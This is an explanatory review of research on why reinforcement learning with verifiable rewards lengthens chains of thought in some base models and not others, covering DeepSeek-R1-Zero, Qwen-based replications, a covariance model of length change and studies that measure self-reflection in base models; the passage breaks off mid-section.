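# How far the growth of chain-of-thought length under reinforcement learning depends on the base model

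## What is the dispute about longer reasoning under reinforcement learning?

A large language model can write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it gives an answer. Since early 2025, researchers have had a simple way to make this reasoning longer. They give the model problems whose answers a program can check and reward it for getting them right, which is a form of reinforcement learning (RL). Over thousands of rounds, the model's responses often grow from hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words) to thousands. They also start to include passages in which the model checks a result, finds a mistake and tries another approach.

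Under reinforcement learning, chains of thought readily grow longer in some base models, but in others they grow differently or hardly at all. Researchers disagree about whether the training produces a new way of reasoning or makes one the model already had more common. Much of the evidence comes from open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) working on mathematics, so the findings may not hold for larger models or other subjects.

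### How the training works

A base model is a language model produced by pretraining on a huge body of text. At each position in the text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts its parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Many developers finish the base model with mid-training, a late stage of training on selected data, often mathematics, code and worked reasoning.

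A base model continues text, so when given a maths problem it may solve it or write another problem, as if continuing a textbook. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found that Llama and DeepSeek base models answered more often when the question was placed in a suitable template, a fixed text that sets up, for instance, a conversation between a user and an assistant. The output depends on the model's prior, meaning the probabilities it gives to possible answers and styles of reasoning before any RL.

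The traditional next step is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs only questions and their correct final answers, not example solutions. A rule compares the model's final answer with the correct one and gives a reward, typically 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLVR as the dominant way to train reasoning models after pretraining. Zero RL is RLVR applied to a base model without supervised fine-tuning first.

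The usual algorithm is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization. In each training step of the run that started the dispute, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. The model picks tokens at random according to its probabilities, so the 16 answers to a question differ. A program checked each answer. The answer's score was its reward minus the average reward for its group of 16, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25, each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes the tokens in positively scored answers somewhat more probable and those in negatively scored answers somewhat less. Clipping limits how much the training objective can gain from shifting a probability in a single update, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model. The updated model then answers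 new questions.

That reward doesn't depend on length or on whether the model checks its work. If answers grow, the obvious explanation is that longer ones were right more often, though Liu and colleagues also found a bias in GRPO's formula that lengthens wrong answers. The model learns only from answers it wrote itself. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, they get the same reward for correctness, and the model learns nothing from them about how to be right. So the starting model matters, and the dispute is over how much of the final behaviour it already contains.

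### R1-Zero and the "aha moment"

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describing DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by zero RL. Guo, Yang and colleagues published a revised account in *Nature* that September, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). The starting model was DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion for each token. In the prompt template, the team instructed the model to reason before answering. They deliberately left out any instruction to reflect or use a particular strategy, because they wanted to see what would develop without one. The reward depended on whether the answer was correct and whether the model put tags around its reasoning.

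The main result was on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for high-school students. In the preprint, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. In the *Nature* version, it rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of many sampled answers raised the score to 86.7% in both versions. The average human competitor scores about 38%.

Response length, the number of tokens in the whole answer, rose from hundreds to thousands as accuracy improved. Guo and colleagues attribute this growth to "intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications". That is slightly too strong, because their methods section shows that they doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200 of 10,400. They report that length and accuracy both jumped as a result. The new limit can't explain the growth before that step, but it contributed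 to the growth afterward.

In the passage that made the model famous, an intermediate version was working on an equation with nested square roots. It squared both sides, arrived at a fourth-degree polynomial, and wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then went back to the original equation and started again. The preprint presents this as the model learning to give a problem more thinking time by re-evaluating its first approach, and it describes such behaviours as arising spontaneously, without explicit programming. The *Nature* version describes the "aha moment" as a sudden increase in the word "wait" during reflection, which is easier to measure. That is an improvement, since one passage from the middle of training can't show that the behaviour was missing at the start.

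The word counts in the supplement to the *Nature* paper support both sides of the dispute. The team tracked ten reflective words, among them "wait", "mistake", "verify", "but" and "check". Their total rose five- to sevenfold over training, so the model was using at least some of them from the beginning. Answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands in the same run, so reflective words may not have become more frequent per token. But "wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. That looks much more like new behavior, although the spikes occurred close to when the length limit changed, which may have contributed to them.

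Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek supply arguments for both sides of the later dispute. They credit RL with the "emergence" of reflection, but they also conclude that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning. In the supplement, they report that DeepSeek-V3-Base was pretrained on web pages and e-books, with no deliberately added synthetic text, but that this data included many answers written by OpenAI models and a good deal of worked reasoning. They say this exposure let the base model generate plausible candidate solutions, from which RL could pick out and improve the good ones.

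To get around the problem of exposure, the team ran zero RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. It reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. This is decent evidence that RL can raise scores without leaked reasoning traces, but weaker evidence about reflection, which scores don't measure. The supplement also reports early experiments with a different 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion one, in which answers grew longer but became repetitive, and AIME accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Larger models did better, and the team attributed the difference to capacity. But size can't be the only factor, since one 7-billion model failed and another succeeded.

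### The replications, and the trouble with Qwen

Other groups soon tried the method on small models. *TinyZero* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), dated 24 January, reproduced it in minimal form on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A day later, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) posted the results of SimpleRL-Zero, which used just 8,000 problems from a standard mathematics collection. Training raised their base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from 16.7% to 33.3% on AIME 2024. That is a gain of only five problems on a thirty-problem exam, but scores on the other tests also rose, and the average across five tests went from 30.2% to 48.8%.

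Response length in that run fell at first, as RL quickly discouraged the base model's habit of writing computer code alongside its prose, and only then began to grow. The team also reported its own "aha moment" after just a few training steps. A few small updates leave little time to build a skill from nothing, so a sceptic could fairly ask whether the base model already had it.

In March, *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reported a larger effort, which trained Qwen2.5 base models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on about 129,000 problems. The team used PPO, an older relative of GRPO that trains a second model to predict the reward, and rewarded only correctness. Accuracy and length again rose together, so the effect did not depend on GRPO or on a reward for format. Hu and colleagues also describe a "step moment" around step 680, when reward and response length both began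 to climb faster and reflection in the answers looked more pronounced on manual inspection. Correct answers with words such as "wait" or "recheck" were longer than the average answer, and they suggest that the model was using extra thinking time to reach them. That may be so, but longer answers have more room for such words anyway, so the comparison is weaker evidence than it seems.

All three projects used Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. This was a sensible choice because, of the base models that Liu and colleagues tested, Qwen2.5 models were the most likely to get at least one right answer in eight tries, which RL needs to get started. But they also answered every test question with no template, which is strange for a base model. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba's pretraining data included questions joined to their answers, so that the models had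 something like supervised fine-tuning before anyone applied RL. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), many of them from the SimpleRL-Zero team, warned in *SimpleRL-Zoo* that Qwen2.5 "may not be representative" because its base models already follow instructions well and reflect on their work.

The early replications therefore showed that long reasoning is easy to obtain from a favourable starting model, but not where it comes from, since nobody had yet run the same training on a model without those advantages. DeepSeek's own run doesn't settle the question either, because Liu and colleagues found self-reflection in DeepSeek-V3-Base as well.

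### Two readings

One view is that RL teaches the model a way of reasoning it lacked. On this view, the base model knows a lot of mathematics but works straight through a problem and stops. Through trial and error, the reward for correct answers trains it to check its work and backtrack, and its answers get longer because these steps take more text.

The other view is that RL amplifies behavior the base model already has. The base model checks its work and backtracks in some of its answers because its training data contains many examples of people doing so. Those answers are correct slightly more often than the rest, so each RL update makes checking and backtracking slightly more common. Behavior that initially appeared in one answer in twenty, for example, may end up in nearly all of them.

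A language model gives every string of tokens a probability above zero, and RL can only reward answers that the model sampled. The claim that RL "creates" a behaviour must therefore mean either that the behaviour was too rare to appear in any reasonable number of samples, or that the model assembled it from pieces it used to write separately. The claim that RL "amplifies" a behaviour requires a rate that someone can measure before training starts, because otherwise the claim would be true of everything a model learns to write.

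The two readings lead to different expectations about the model before training. If RL amplifies existing behavior, a few hundred answers from the base model, in a template that suits it, should contain real checking and backtracking. If RL creates the behavior, they should contain little or none, or only the words for it, such as a "wait" with no check after it.

The two accounts predict different results when several base models get the same training. If training amplifies existing habits, models that already reflect should lengthen their answers easily, while the others should keep their answers short or pad them with repetition. If training creates new habits, a good enough recipe should bring quite different models to a similar style of reasoning, though some may take longer. The test only works if the problems suit each model, because a model that never gets an answer right won't learn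 under either account.

Finally, the two views differ on how much of the behaviour researchers can recover without RL. If it is already in the base model, a well-chosen prompt should draw out much of it, and so should sampling many answers and keeping the best. Researchers usually measure this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Under amplification, a base model given enough tries should solve most of what the RL-trained model solves, while under creation a gap should remain however many tries it gets. Fine-tuning on a few examples of long reasoning is a less clear test, because success could mean either that the examples brought out existing behaviour or that they taught something new.

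Both accounts still appear in recent papers. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, repeats the original account, in which reflection arises spontaneously during RL. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied zero RL to a trillion-parameter model. They refer to a "discovery vs. sharpening" debate and propose that both happen in turn, with an early phase that extends what the model can solve and a longer one that refines how it solves it. But they also describe the early phase as unlocking "dormant pathways" and their method as amplifying reasoning tokens that the base model gives very low probability, so whether this counts as discovery depends on how low that probability was.

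## Why should the starting model decide whether answers get longer?

The starting model matters because RL trains a model on its own attempts, and before the first update those come from the base model alone. A reward for correctness makes answers longer if the base model's longer attempts at a question are right more often than its shorter ones, and shorter if they are right less often. The same questions and reward can therefore lengthen one base model's answers and shorten another's.

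### A rule for the simplest case

Suppose a model answers one question many times. A program discards the wrong answers, and training refits the model to the rest, so that it produces each kind of answer as often as that kind appears among those that remain. GRPO is more complicated, and its normalisation terms themselves affect length, but this simpler version can be solved in a few lines of algebra.

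Let L be the length of an answer, R its reward (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and E[ ] an average over the model's answers. The mean length starts at E[L]. After the round only right answers count, so the mean becomes E[LR] / E[R], the tokens in right answers divided by the number of right answers. The change is

E[LR] / E[R] − E[L] = (E[LR] − E[L]E[R]) / E[R] = Cov(L, R) / E[R].

The covariance, Cov(L, R), is positive if longer answers tend to be right and negative if shorter ones do. E[R] is the model's accuracy. The change in mean length also equals the share of wrong answers times how much longer right answers are than wrong ones, on average. If right answers average 100 tokens longer, a model that is right half the time gains 50 tokens in a round, and a model that is right 95% of the time gains 5, so easy questions barely change length.

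### A common habit and a rare one

Two hypothetical models, A and B, differ only in how often they reflect. Both write either a reflective answer of 600 tokens, which is right 60% of the time, or a direct answer of 200 tokens, which is right 40% of the time. Model A reflects in 20% of its answers and Model B in 0.1%.

Model A starts with a mean length of 280 tokens and an accuracy of 44%. The covariance is 12.8, and 12.8 / 0.44 is about 29, so one round takes the mean to 309. There is also a shortcut. Each round multiplies the odds of reflection (reflective answers per direct answer) by the ratio of the two success rates, 60/40 or 1.5. If those rates stay fixed, the rest follows:

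| Rounds | Model A reflects | Model A mean length | Model B reflects | Model B mean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 280 | 0.1% | 200 |
| 1 | 27% | 309 | 0.15% | 201 |
| 10 | 94% | 574 | 5.5% | 222 |
| 20 | 99.9% | 600 | 77% | 508 |

Model B follows the same curve as Model A, about 14 rounds behind, so after ten rounds A seems to have learned to reflect and B seems unable to. B gains only 0.2 tokens in its first round. Around round 17, when half its answers include reflection, it gains about 40 tokens a round and its accuracy climbs too, although nothing about the training has changed. Someone watching the length curve would see a long flat stretch and then a sharp rise, and might well call it an "aha moment".

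The late spike of "wait" in DeepSeek-R1-Zero has roughly this shape, and so does the "step moment" in Open-Reasoner-Zero. A sudden rise is therefore no evidence that RL created the skill. It doesn't prove amplification either, because a new skill could also appear late and spread fast.

Checking the base model by hand may not settle the matter either. Someone who reads 300 of Model B's answers has a 26% chance of finding at least one reflective answer, and would need to read about 3,000 for a 95% chance. Plotting the odds of reflection on a logarithmic scale throughout training is a better check, because in this idealised case amplification gives a straight line that runs back to the base model.

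The arithmetic so far assumes an unlimited number of answers, but a GRPO run samples only a small group per question. A group with no reflective answers provides no evidence that reflection increases reward. A group of 8 contains at least one reflective answer 83% of the time for Model A, but only 0.8% of the time (about one group in 125) for Model B. In a short run, Model B may get better at direct answers and show a healthy reward curve, with no sign that it has missed the benefit of reflection.

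### The same arithmetic in trained networks

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) studied a case simple enough to prove theorems about. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to decide whether a string of 50 bits has odd or even parity. A quarter of the training examples showed a running calculation, with one step per bit, before the answer, and the rest gave only the answer. The networks learned the calculation but never learned to get the answer in one step, so their long answers were right and their short ones were right only about half the time. RL on only a handful of sequences then raised accuracy from chance to 100% and length from 1 token to 50.

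If long answers are always right and short ones are right half the time, keeping only right answers doubles the odds of a long answer each round. Tsilivis and colleagues proved that this happens in a simpler linear model, and that the number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the odds against long answers. If long answers start at 0.1% of the total, nine doublings of the odds take them past a third.

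The one-third mark matters because accuracy is measured under greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. Under this method, the model switches from giving only short answers to giving only long ones once long answers exceed a third of its samples. One round can take the share of long answers in its samples from 25% to 40% while the greedy score jumps from chance to perfect, so part of the apparent suddenness can come from the measurement.

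They also pretrained three networks to multiply seven-digit numbers, with worked calculations in 10% of the examples. None learned the long method, so RL had nothing to amplify and could not make up for the failure. Including worked calculations in the training data isn't enough if the model can't produce them itself.

### Gradient updates are harder on rare habits

The worked example is also too favourable to Model B in another way. GRPO makes small adjustments to the model's existing probabilities each round, and a behaviour that rarely appears gets few of them. In the simplest model of such an update, each behaviour has one adjustable score, which changes in proportion to the behaviour's probability times its advantage (how far its reward exceeds the model's average reward). Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a post on how a model's state before RL shapes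 what it learns, works through this version.

If the first update to Model A still multiplies its odds of reflection by 1.5, the first update to Model B multiplies B's odds by about 1.0025. B then needs roughly 400 rounds, instead of 14, to reach the 20% at which A began.

There is some indirect evidence that something like this holds in real training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the same product of prevalence and advantage to forecast how safety-relevant behaviours change during RL. The forecasts were more accurate with both factors than with prevalence alone. The evidence is indirect because those behaviours are not reasoning length and the starting point was a fine-tuned model.

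In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) deliberately varied how likely a model was to produce the rewarded answer before training. The model earned the reward only for reproducing the exact wording of a film line about life and a box of chocolates. Copies fine-tuned to make the line more likely learned it quickly, while copies fine-tuned to suppress it never did. Among models without this fine-tuning, Qwen2-7B initially produced the line about 3.5% of the time and learned it after 40 steps without progress. Qwen3-1.7B, which started at about 0.5%, never learned it. These two models also differ in size and generation, so the fine-tuned copies are the cleaner comparison. The 40-step plateau is the more useful warning, because anyone who stopped the run at that point would have wrongly concluded that Qwen2-7B could not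 learn the line.

When Clay and colleagues gave attempts partial credit for coming closer to the target, RL could teach behaviours even if the starting model had almost no chance of producing them. The usual RLVR reward, however, gives no credit for a nearly correct answer or a half-formed habit of checking.

One objection is that the starting model should stop mattering if training goes on long enough. *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Li and Zou, 2025) gives a formula for the end point of training, assuming that each reasoning pattern keeps a fixed success rate and that the objective penalises drift from the starting model with strength β. In the best final model, each pattern's probability is then proportional to its starting probability times e^(success rate / β). With β at 0.001, a typical value, reflection's 20-point advantage multiplies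 its odds by e^200, enough to outweigh any plausible starting disadvantage. With β at 0.1 the factor is only 7.4, so Model A would finish with reflection in 65% of its answers and Model B in 0.7%.

So under a weak penalty, the prior mostly determines how long training takes to converge. That can still decide the outcome, because real runs have limited training time. Chen and colleagues also analysed what happens when a decent second-best pattern hinders learning of a rare best one. Their theorem gives an upper bound on the training time needed, which can grow faster than exponentially as the best pattern gets rarer, though the true time may be much shorter. Still, when they fine-tuned copies of a model on different mixes of patterns for long arithmetic problems, some copies converged on the best pattern quickly and others struggled first.

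### When answers should get shorter

The covariance rule does not inherently favour long answers. If Model A's reflective answers were right 40% of the time, like its direct ones, its mean length would stay at 280. If they were right only 30% of the time, because reflection led the model to abandon correct answers, one round would cut the mean to 263.

Self-reflection makes answers longer but may not make them more accurate. Liu and colleagues found that self-reflection in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers did not necessarily go with higher accuracy. In *Beyond Markovian*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that a model that never reflects can reach the best possible score under the standard RL objective, since it can learn the steps that lead to each right answer. A reflective model takes a wrong step first and then uses tokens to undo it. The theorem rules out the idea that RL must eventually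 produce reflection, but it doesn't show that reflection is useless in practice, because real models are far from that optimum on hard problems.

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing the rule directly in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*. They trained 3-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models, both already instruction-tuned, under several rewards. One was the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to a reference answer after writing its chain of thought. Under this reward, chains of thought on maths problems with short answers shrank at first and later recovered. On proofs, they fell from 474 tokens to 9 in Llama and from 226 to 5 in Qwen, leaving little more than formatting.

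To find out why, researchers had the Llama model write 1,000 chains of thought for each of 100 problems per dataset before any reinforcement learning, and measured how length correlated with reward. On the proofs, pooling all the chains gave a very weak positive correlation, which would suggest slight growth, but the average correlation within individual problems was clearly negative. The within-problem correlation is the relevant one because GRPO and similar methods compare answers to the same problem. The pooled correlation also reflects differences between problems, such as hard ones drawing both longer answers and more failures.

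On the maths problems, the within-question correlation was again negative for the logarithmic reward. It was slightly positive when the reward was the plain probability of the right answer, and length did not dip in that case. Nor did it dip under ordinary right-or-wrong rewards. This is because a logarithm magnifies differences between tiny probabilities. A fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 sharply lowers the logarithmic reward but barely changes the plain probability. Different rewards can therefore push length in different directions even for the same chains from the same model, so the starting model doesn't decide the outcome alone.

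Under the right-or-wrong reward on those maths problems, Qwen's chains roughly doubled, from 222 to 452 tokens, while Llama's barely changed, from 327 to 321. Llama's result is roughly what we would expect from a weak correlation. However, the correlation plots cover only Llama, so they can't confirm that Qwen's longer chains were already better before training.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues admit that they have "no complete explanation" for the length changes. The initial correlation explains the early fall but not the later recovery on maths. Penalising short chains preserved length but reduced performance, so the lost tokens apparently contributed little. The logarithmic reward affects the chain of thought but also trains the model directly on the reference answer, so the experiment is a less clean test than it first appears.

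A model can also start out too verbose. He, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *JustRL*, applied plain GRPO to a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on outputs from its larger R1 model. This model had already learned to write very long responses, but they shrank from about 8,000 tokens (7,000 in one caption) to between 4,000 and 5,000 by step 1,000, without a length penalty, while the reward rose. Length then held steady while the reward kept climbing, so the later gains did not depend on longer answers. Over the full run, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 29.9% to 52.6%.

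He and colleagues call this compression organic and do not isolate its cause. The limit of about 15,000 tokens on a response probably contributes. An answer that runs into the limit usually has no final result for the program to check, so it counts as wrong. The longest answers therefore fail more often, regardless of the quality of their reasoning. Adding an explicit penalty for answers close to the limit made AIME accuracy level off at 50% instead of 55%.

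### Where the simple picture fails

With a finite number of samples, the outcome depends on luck as well as on the prior. Geodesic simulated a model with three options, two of them equally good and given the same starting probability. Which of the two won depended on what the model happened to sample early in the run, so a single run per base model is weak evidence about that base model. Small batches and large updates strengthened this effect. When one of the two good options starts out even slightly more common, exact gradient updates widen its lead, whereas keeping right answers and refitting would leave their ratio unchanged. A base model that leans towards long answers could therefore end up writing more of them even when an equally accurate short style is available.

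Training on one question can also change the answers to others, because the same parameters produce all of them. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) describes a winner-take-all effect in which strategies from problems that the model often solves spread to its other problems. If direct answers do best on the easy questions in a training set, training could also shorten answers to hard questions where checking would have helped. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation similar to the one behind the worked example, and concludes that training can make a correct approach less likely if it is less general than competing approaches.

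The biggest simplification is the assumption that reflection stays equally good throughout, always 60% against 40%. Chen and colleagues tested something close to this by giving models the opening of an answer in a particular style, before and after RL, and comparing how often they finished it correctly. RL moved the models towards the more successful styles, while each style's success rate often stayed much the same, most clearly on a simple number puzzle. Even on that puzzle, this was often rather than always true, and the models had been fine-tuned on these tasks beforehand.

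Tsilivis and colleagues found a case where the assumption failed. They fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter Llama base model on grade-school maths problems, with worked reasoning in only 5% of the examples, and then applied GRPO. At first, as expected, long answers that imitated the worked examples gradually replaced the short ones. Accuracy soon matched that of a model fine-tuned with worked reasoning in every example. Then accuracy and answer length kept rising, and the style of the answers no longer resembled the fine-tuning data. Tsilivis and colleagues suspect that this second phase draws on what Llama learned in pretraining. To test this, someone would have to look for the same style in the base model's own answers.

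## Do base models check and revise their answers before reinforcement learning?

Since early 2025, several groups have tested base models on problems before any RL and looked for reflection in the answers. Nearly every model they examined sometimes checks or revises its work. It is much less clear how often this happens, because the count depends heavily on the method. Much of this reflection doesn't lead to a right answer.

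### Reflection before the first update

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this test within weeks of DeepSeek's preprint, in a pilot study titled *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*. They gave base models from five families 500 questions from MATH, a standard collection of competition problems. Each model answered every question eight times at each of ten temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0 (a higher temperature makes the model pick less probable tokens more often), which gave 40,000 answers per model. They then searched the answers for phrases that suggest reflection, and people verified the phrases.

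Liu, Chen and colleagues found phrases that suggest self-checking in every model family they tested except Llama-3.x. Qwen2.5 models, which produced the most, wrote "rethink" and "recheck", Microsoft's Rho-Math wrote "re-evaluate", and DeepSeek-Math wrote "let's think again". Without any RL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also corrected itself on the question that the SimpleRL-Zero project had used to illustrate its "aha moment".

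The pilot did not test DeepSeek-V3-Base, the most important model here because it was the starting point for R1-Zero. Liu and colleagues tested it in their March 2025 paper on 500 MATH questions, using R1-Zero's template. They report "a decent amount of self-reflections" and print three examples. In one, about Pascal's Triangle, the model breaks off a calculation with "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again", and then writes a correct formula for the number of entries in the first n rows. The "awkward silence" resembles writing on web forums, and the model may well have learned it there. In another example, the model notices that an equation has no valid solution and proposes to look for an error. The third contains an "Aha!", but the word only introduces a new idea, and the model doesn't check anything.

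DeepSeek-V3-Base was the least likely of the models in that paper to answer a question given without a template, so Liu and colleagues call it a nearly pure base model. Its reflection is therefore hard to attribute to the question-and-answer training they suspect in Qwen2.5. The reflection could still come from the worked reasoning that DeepSeek acknowledges is in its pretraining data.

*From Emergence to Control* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports the lowest figure. The researchers searched Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers to MATH500, a 500-question test drawn from MATH, for reflective words and found them in about 0.6%, which would be three answers if the model answered each question once. A Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's outputs reflected in almost 100% of its answers.

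Zhu and colleagues then took the fine-tuned model's reasoning up to the point where it was about to write "wait" or a similar word, pasted it into the base model's prompt, and let the base model continue. The base model produced a reflective word 18.6% of the time. They read this as a hidden capacity for reflection, and it is at least evidence that the base model can identify where reflection would fit. But a base model is built to continue text in the style of its prompt, and the pasted text came from a model that reflects often. Zero RL includes no such text in the prompt, so the relevant rate at the start of training is closer to 0.6% than to 18.6%.

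### How to count a second thought

The word "wait", the best-known marker of reflection, is a poor one for base models. Both papers by Liu and colleagues exclude it because base models often ramble or drift off topic and use the word without checking anything. In the model Zhu and colleagues studied, which was fine-tuned on long reasoning, "wait" made up 97.2% of all keyword hits. Counting "wait" therefore detects the style of trained models and misses most reflection in base models, which tend to write "recheck" or "think again" instead. This makes reflection look newer than it is, and some of the late spike in "wait" in DeepSeek-R1-Zero could be a change in vocabulary.

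Other keywords also produce false matches. For the March paper, Liu and colleagues cut their list to 15 phrases and dropped "try again", which the pilot had kept. Even "check again" can mislead. In one answer, the plan was to test values of k in turn and, if a value failed, to "increase k and check again", which describes a loop rather than doubt about earlier work.

Liu and colleagues also had a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, judge whether each answer contained reflection. A judge can catch reflection that uses none of the listed phrases, but it also makes mistakes. One model, asked for the largest multiple of 3 below 500 that is also a multiple of 4, tried 496, saw that 3 does not divide it, and moved on to 492. The judge labeled this as reflection, though it is an ordinary search. Liu and colleagues combined the two methods so that each would filter out the other's false positives.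 If an answer has to pass both tests, as they seem to intend, the count includes fewer false positives but misses any reflection without a keyword.

The result for Llama depends heavily on the keyword list. The pilot found no reflective keywords in Llama-3.1-8B's output, but the March paper, which used a revised list, reports that Llama models frequently use "think again". Neither finding shows that Llama checks its work, but the pilot's result is better read as meaning that reflective phrases were rare or worded differently from those on its list.

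Zeng and colleagues argue in SimpleRL-Zoo that keywords such as "recheck", "wait" and "however" are only weakly related to real checking. During RL on DeepSeek-Math-7B, they measured the share of answers containing such keywords and the share in which GPT-4o found verification, backtracking or two other behaviours. The keyword share stayed low and flat, while the share GPT-4o identified rose clearly. After reading the answers, they concluded that many of the behaviours appeared without a keyword.

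Keyword searches probably do miss some checking, since a model can substitute its solution back into the equation without saying that it is verifying anything. But the evidence is weaker than it looks. The other two behaviours, breaking a problem into subgoals and working through cases, are not reflection, so there is no reason to expect the word "recheck" alongside them. GPT-4o was also prompted to "actively identify and emphasize beneficial behaviors", which encourages over-counting. One of the printed examples of verification, an answer about the angle between two lines, computes a dot product and two lengths once each to get the result, so it solves the problem without checking anything. An example of backtracking presented as containing no keyword includes "Let's try again", although "try again" is on the keyword list.

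A stricter definition of reflection can bring its measured rate close to zero. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) counts an answer only if it contains a cue word and GPT-4o agrees that the model dropped one strategy for another, so double-checking a sum doesn't qualify. By this standard, reflection occurred in about 5% of DeepSeek-R1's answers on MATH-500, and in a separate analysis the figure was 0.25% or less. On the same test, Zhu and colleagues found reflection in almost 100% of the answers from a small model trained to imitate R1. The models differ, but most of the gap must come from the definition.

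The measured rate of reflection also depends on the sampling temperature and how answers are counted. Liu and colleagues saw more reflection at higher temperatures, which makes sense if doubting a step is usually a less probable continuation than carrying on. They counted a question if any of its eight answers contained reflection. If 5% of answers contain reflection, independently of one another, about a third of questions will be counted. The same model can therefore appear to reflect much more often when results are reported by question rather than by answer.

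Templates matter because a model that doesn't try to solve the problem can't check its solution. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five maths tests with no template, 26.5% with Qwen's own template and 0.0% with R1-Zero's. A search for reflection under R1-Zero's template would mostly show the mismatch between the template and the model. In the pilot, Liu and colleagues chose the best template for each model before counting. That is sensible, but the Qwen models and Llama therefore answered under different templates, which could explain part of the difference between the families.

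### Correcting planted mistakes

Counting how often a model reflects spontaneously misses models that could correct an error but seldom have reason to. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), from Essential AI, reports a test that supplies the error. The researchers took problems with correct worked solutions and had a strong model, usually DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-4o, introduce small arithmetic or logic errors that led to a wrong answer. They then appended "Wait," to the altered solution and let the model under test continue.

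The team calls this situational reflection because the mistake is someone else's. To test self-reflection, they gave each model its own wrong solutions, again followed by "Wait,". To compare checkpoints of a given size on the same questions, they kept only questions that all of them had failed, which makes this set hard.

They ran both tests on 40 checkpoints of OLMo-2, saved at different points in the pretraining of models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. OLMo-2's developers publish these checkpoints, so anyone can watch an ability develop long before RL. The six problem sets covered maths, code, logic and trivia, which gave 240 pairs of checkpoint and problem set. The models corrected a planted error at least once in 231 of these pairs, and corrected an error of their own at least once in 154.

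Those totals are less impressive than they sound, because a single success is enough for a pair to count, and one of the maths sets contained 9,070 corrupted solutions. The definition of success is also broad. The team counts reflection as explicit when the model says that something is wrong, and as implicit when it gets the right answer without saying so. A model that ignored the faulty solution and started afresh, or already knew the answer to a trivia question, would still be recorded as showing implicit reflection.

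The explicit cases are more convincing. A 7-billion-parameter checkpoint trained on 198 billion tokens, a small fraction of its eventual total, continued one faulty solution with "we forgot the cow! So the answer is 8." DeepSeek-V3 labeled the answers, and its labels were compared with human ones. Its labels of explicit reflection were correct at least 95% of the time, but it missed between 24% and 39% of the real cases, so the rates are, if anything, underestimates.

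The trend across checkpoints matters more than the totals. The table shows how three measures correlate with the logarithm of pretraining compute. A correlation of 1 would mean that the measure rises in a perfectly straight line.

| Problem set | Corrects planted errors | Points out its own errors | Corrects its own errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
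| Predicting a program's input | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Predicting a program's output | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| School maths, cleaned version | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.09 |

With more pretraining, the models got steadily better at fixing mistakes that weren't their own. They also pointed out their own mistakes more often, but except on one of the coding tasks, they became only a little better at fixing them. On the school maths problems, the rate at which they said they were wrong rose much more consistently than the rate at which they corrected themselves. This is partly because the questions were hard, and a model may recognise that an answer is wrong but still be unable to solve the problem. Still, the results suggest that during pretraining, models learn to use the language of self-correction before they get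 much better at correcting themselves.

The supplied "Wait," does some of the work. On the cleaned school maths set, the team compared it with no added word at all and with the blunter "Wait, I made a mistake". Models recovered from some planted errors with no prompt, and more often as pretraining went on. Accuracy with "Wait," followed a simple mixture:

accuracy with "Wait," = e × (accuracy when told of a mistake) + (1 − e) × (accuracy without a prompt or any explicit reflection)

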